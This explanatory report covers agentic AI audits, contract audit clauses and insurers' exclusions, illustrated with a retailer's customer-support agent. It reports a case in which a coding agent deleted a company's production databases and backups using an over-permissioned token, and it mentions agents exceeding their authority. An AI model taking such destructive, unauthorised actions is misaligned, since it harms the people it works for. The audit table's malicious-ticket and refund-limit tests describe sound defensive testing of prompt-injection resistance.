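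The survey found more checking before deployment than after it. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported tests for data leaks and periodic reviews. This falls short of the "continuous, conditional assurance" that, according to The Paypers, the FCA wants for agents.

These results are self-reported and describe only the firms that took part. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total. The questions about third-party systems covered AI in general, including ordinary models that score transactions for fraud. Retailers may well demand less than banks, because no financial supervisor asks them how they oversee their suppliers.

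### Drata's data on security questions

Companies often send vendors a security questionnaire before buying their software. Help Net Security reports that Drata, a compliance software company that helps vendors answer these questionnaires, processed more than 2.1 million questions in nine months, and that AI-specific questions became over 30% more frequent. Those questions fell into five themes: which agents are running, what they may do, whose identity they use, whether they behave as expected, and whether the vendor can prove all this.

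These themes closely match the work of an agent audit. Such data could be better evidence than a survey because it records what buyers actually asked. But Drata announced the figures alongside its agent product and didn't explain how it classified or counted the questions. The 2.1 million covers security questions of every kind, and Drata didn't give a starting point for the increase. A 30% rise could be from 10,000 AI questions to 13,000 or from 500,000 to 650,000. One large customer could also raise the count by thousands by adding one question to the form it sends to every supplier.

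Drata also claims that 89% of companies leave questions "in that category" unanswered, but it is unclear whether the category is the request for proof or AI questions generally. If most vendors leave such questions blank and still make sales, buyers can't be requiring answers before they buy, but the data doesn't include how many sales failed.

AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani goes further in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026): "Businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed." The Bank and FCA survey contradicts this, since four in five firms had deployed agents but few understood their suppliers' systems deeply. Legal worries may still delay larger or riskier uses.

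### The terms buyers seek

According to Lewis Silkin, the survey found that financial firms are increasingly focusing on certain terms in AI contracts, including audit and oversight rights, transparency about a model's behaviour and limits, incident management, control over model updates, and liability. This is evidence of what buyers ask for, but not of how often suppliers agree to it.

An audit right lets the buyer or its chosen auditor examine the agent instead of accepting the vendor's report. This right has little value without access to logs. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises requiring records of tool calls, approvals, policy exceptions, outputs and security events, in enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did. The auditor compares these records with an "authorized action profile", which lists the agent's purpose, the systems and data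 it may access, and which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. Without that list, the vendor and the buyer could agree on what the agent did but still dispute whether it was allowed to do it.

Notice of model changes gives the buyer time to retest the agent. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records members of the AI Consortium, a Bank of England advisory group, discussing how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. The support agent's vendor may have the same problem if another company develops its model. The vendor can safely promise the retailer 30 days' notice only if the developer gives it at least that much.

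Liability terms determine who pays when the agent exceeds its authority. Mayer Brown recommends confirming that an unauthorised transaction or disclosure counts as a breach of contract. The retailer should also check the cap on damages. If the vendor's liability is limited to one year's fees of $100,000, the retailer could recover at most five cents per customer after a leak of all 2 million customer records.

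Suppliers can also change, partway through a contract, how they use AI. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* warns that services added later may get less scrutiny than the original ones. It adds that when a supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the customer can't treat those checks as an independent safeguard.

### An audit clause for the support agent

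A clause that reads only "The customer may audit the service on reasonable notice" would leave almost everything open to dispute. The table shows what a more useful clause might specify. The limits on refunds and email come from the retailer's own rules, and the deadlines are examples that the parties would negotiate.

| Subject | What the clause would specify |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent as the retailer uses it, with its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and sub-agents, including anything the vendor adds later |
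| Permitted actions | Read the order and customer record for the current ticket; refund up to $200 to the original card; email only the address on file |
| Prohibited actions | Export the customer list, edit contact details, or change its own permissions or logs |
| Auditor | A firm the retailer chooses that neither built, runs nor monitors the agent; the vendor may object only to a competitor or a firm that refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement |
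| Timing | Before launch, once a year, and within 30 days of a serious incident |
| Access | The configuration, a test environment running the live version, and full traces of 500 randomly chosen runs, including the parameters of each tool call |
| Tests | A $201 refund, a request for another customer's record, a timed withdrawal of access, and 900 malicious tickets written for this audit |
| Pass marks | The refund tool rejects the $201 request, the lookup returns no other customer's record, all services refuse calls within five minutes of withdrawal, and no malicious ticket causes a wrongful refund |
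| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model or tool, with time to retest and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails; urgent security fixes may go live at once, with notice the same day |
| Repairs | The vendor fixes serious faults within 10 working days, and the auditor retests with new cases |
| Cost and remedies | The retailer pays for routine audits and the vendor for retests after a failure; the retailer may suspend the agent and stop paying until it passes |

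The retailer still needs this clause because its audit right under data protection law concerns personal data. The vendor could argue that the right doesn't cover refund limits or a test with 900 malicious tickets.

The vendor could reasonably object to the workload. If it had 1,000 customers and each audit took two days of staff time, it would need about nine full-time employees just to help auditors. A shared audit would reduce this work for the parts every customer uses, such as the vendor's own security and the agent's general resistance to injected instructions. The retailer's auditor could then concentrate on what differs between customers, mainly credentials, limits and connected tools. A certificate could serve as the shared audit, provided that the contract gives the retailer the report and test results behind it.

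### What insurers exclude

Insurers have changed some kinds of policy much more than others. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, and their general wording determined whether they covered a loss involving AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. An insurer that hasn't separated AI from its other risks has little reason to ask for an agent audit. AIUC estimates that silent cover makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI and says the risk is largely unpriced. AIUC has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown.

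| Type of policy | Changes in 2025 and 2026 | Possible effect for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026 | No cover if an email from the agent wrongly calls a customer a fraudster |
| Professional and directors' liability | Some insurers sought "absolute" exclusions for any use of AI | A dispute whenever AI played some part in the claim |
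| Cyber | Mostly clearer wording; some added cover, often with low limits | Data theft by an attacker may be covered; the agent's own mistake may not |
| Separate AI liability | New policies for wrong decisions and misuse of tools | Possible cover if the agent discloses a customer's data |

National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes general liability forms published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. The forms exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that doesn't require AI to be the only cause of the harm. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion that may apply to almost any use or failure of AI.

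Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force across 49 US states by mid-2026. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, cautions in the same article that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. The number of records therefore does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

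Most cyber insurers seem to be taking a different approach. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) found that they were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, though some were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for agents that work as designed but make an expensive decision. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026) also finds that cyber insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions. It adds that a company attacked by someone else's agent is more likely to be covered than the company whose agent attacked it.

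Cyber insurance is usually written for losses caused by intruders, so it may not cover the owner of a faulty agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of PocketOS, a software company whose coding agent deleted its production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used a valid access token with too many permissions, so there may have been no unauthorised access to trigger a policy. Cyber insurers that explicitly cover AI may still pay much less on AI claims. The article describes a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on such a claim.

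Separate policies are meant to fill this gap. Armilla AI (2026), a specialist insurance firm, offers up to $25 million in cover, including for claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and improper tool use. *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (Chaucer and Armilla AI, 2026) describes a package that combines Chaucer's cyber policy, which covers breaches, with an Armilla policy that covers harm from an agent's actions where no cyber event occurred. A retailer that bought only the cyber policy might have no cover for the agent's mistakes. Liability insurance pays for claims by other people, so it might not reimburse the retailer for its own loss from fifty wrongful refunds.

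### What insurers ask, and whether audits lower premiums

It is harder to establish what insurers ask about agents than what they exclude. National Law Review reports that insurers are adding underwriting questions about AI, which help them decide whether to offer cover and at what price. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities and compares the customer's risk management with international standards before it commits to cover. It refuses some risks altogether, including medical diagnostics.

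Armilla says that each of its policies includes independent certification of the AI system, so anyone who buys one must accept an outside assessment. But Armilla also sells the insurance, much as AIUC does. AIUC's ElevenLabs policy also required a certificate. These two sellers seem to be the closest the insurance market has come to requiring agent audits, and their conditions apply only to customers who want their policies.

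The usual cyber insurance questions are a poor substitute for an audit. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard security controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%). Multi-factor login, for example, can confirm an agent's identity but not whether a refund is justified. She classified the incidents herself, and the percentage is not an estimate for agents alone because the incidents also include harmful text and biased decisions.

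No insurer appears to have publicly announced a discount for audited agents. AIUC's founders hope certified agents will get better terms, but the company's announcement of the ElevenLabs policy presents certification as a way to get cover at all. An insurer might privately charge an audited customer less, because underwriters often use their judgement.

Insurers also lack the claims data to calculate a discount. Suppose 2% of companies with unaudited agents make a claim each year, compared with 1% of those with audited agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group for a year. Only a handful of AIUC-1 certificate holders are publicly known. Even a clear difference might not prove that audits work, because careful companies may be more likely to buy them.

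An audit of one company's agent would also do little about the loss that worries insurers most. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. A faulty model update could affect thousands of audited agents on the same day. Strict limits on what each agent can do would still make each claim smaller, so insurers have reason to ask about refund caps and access to customer records even if they never ask for an audit.
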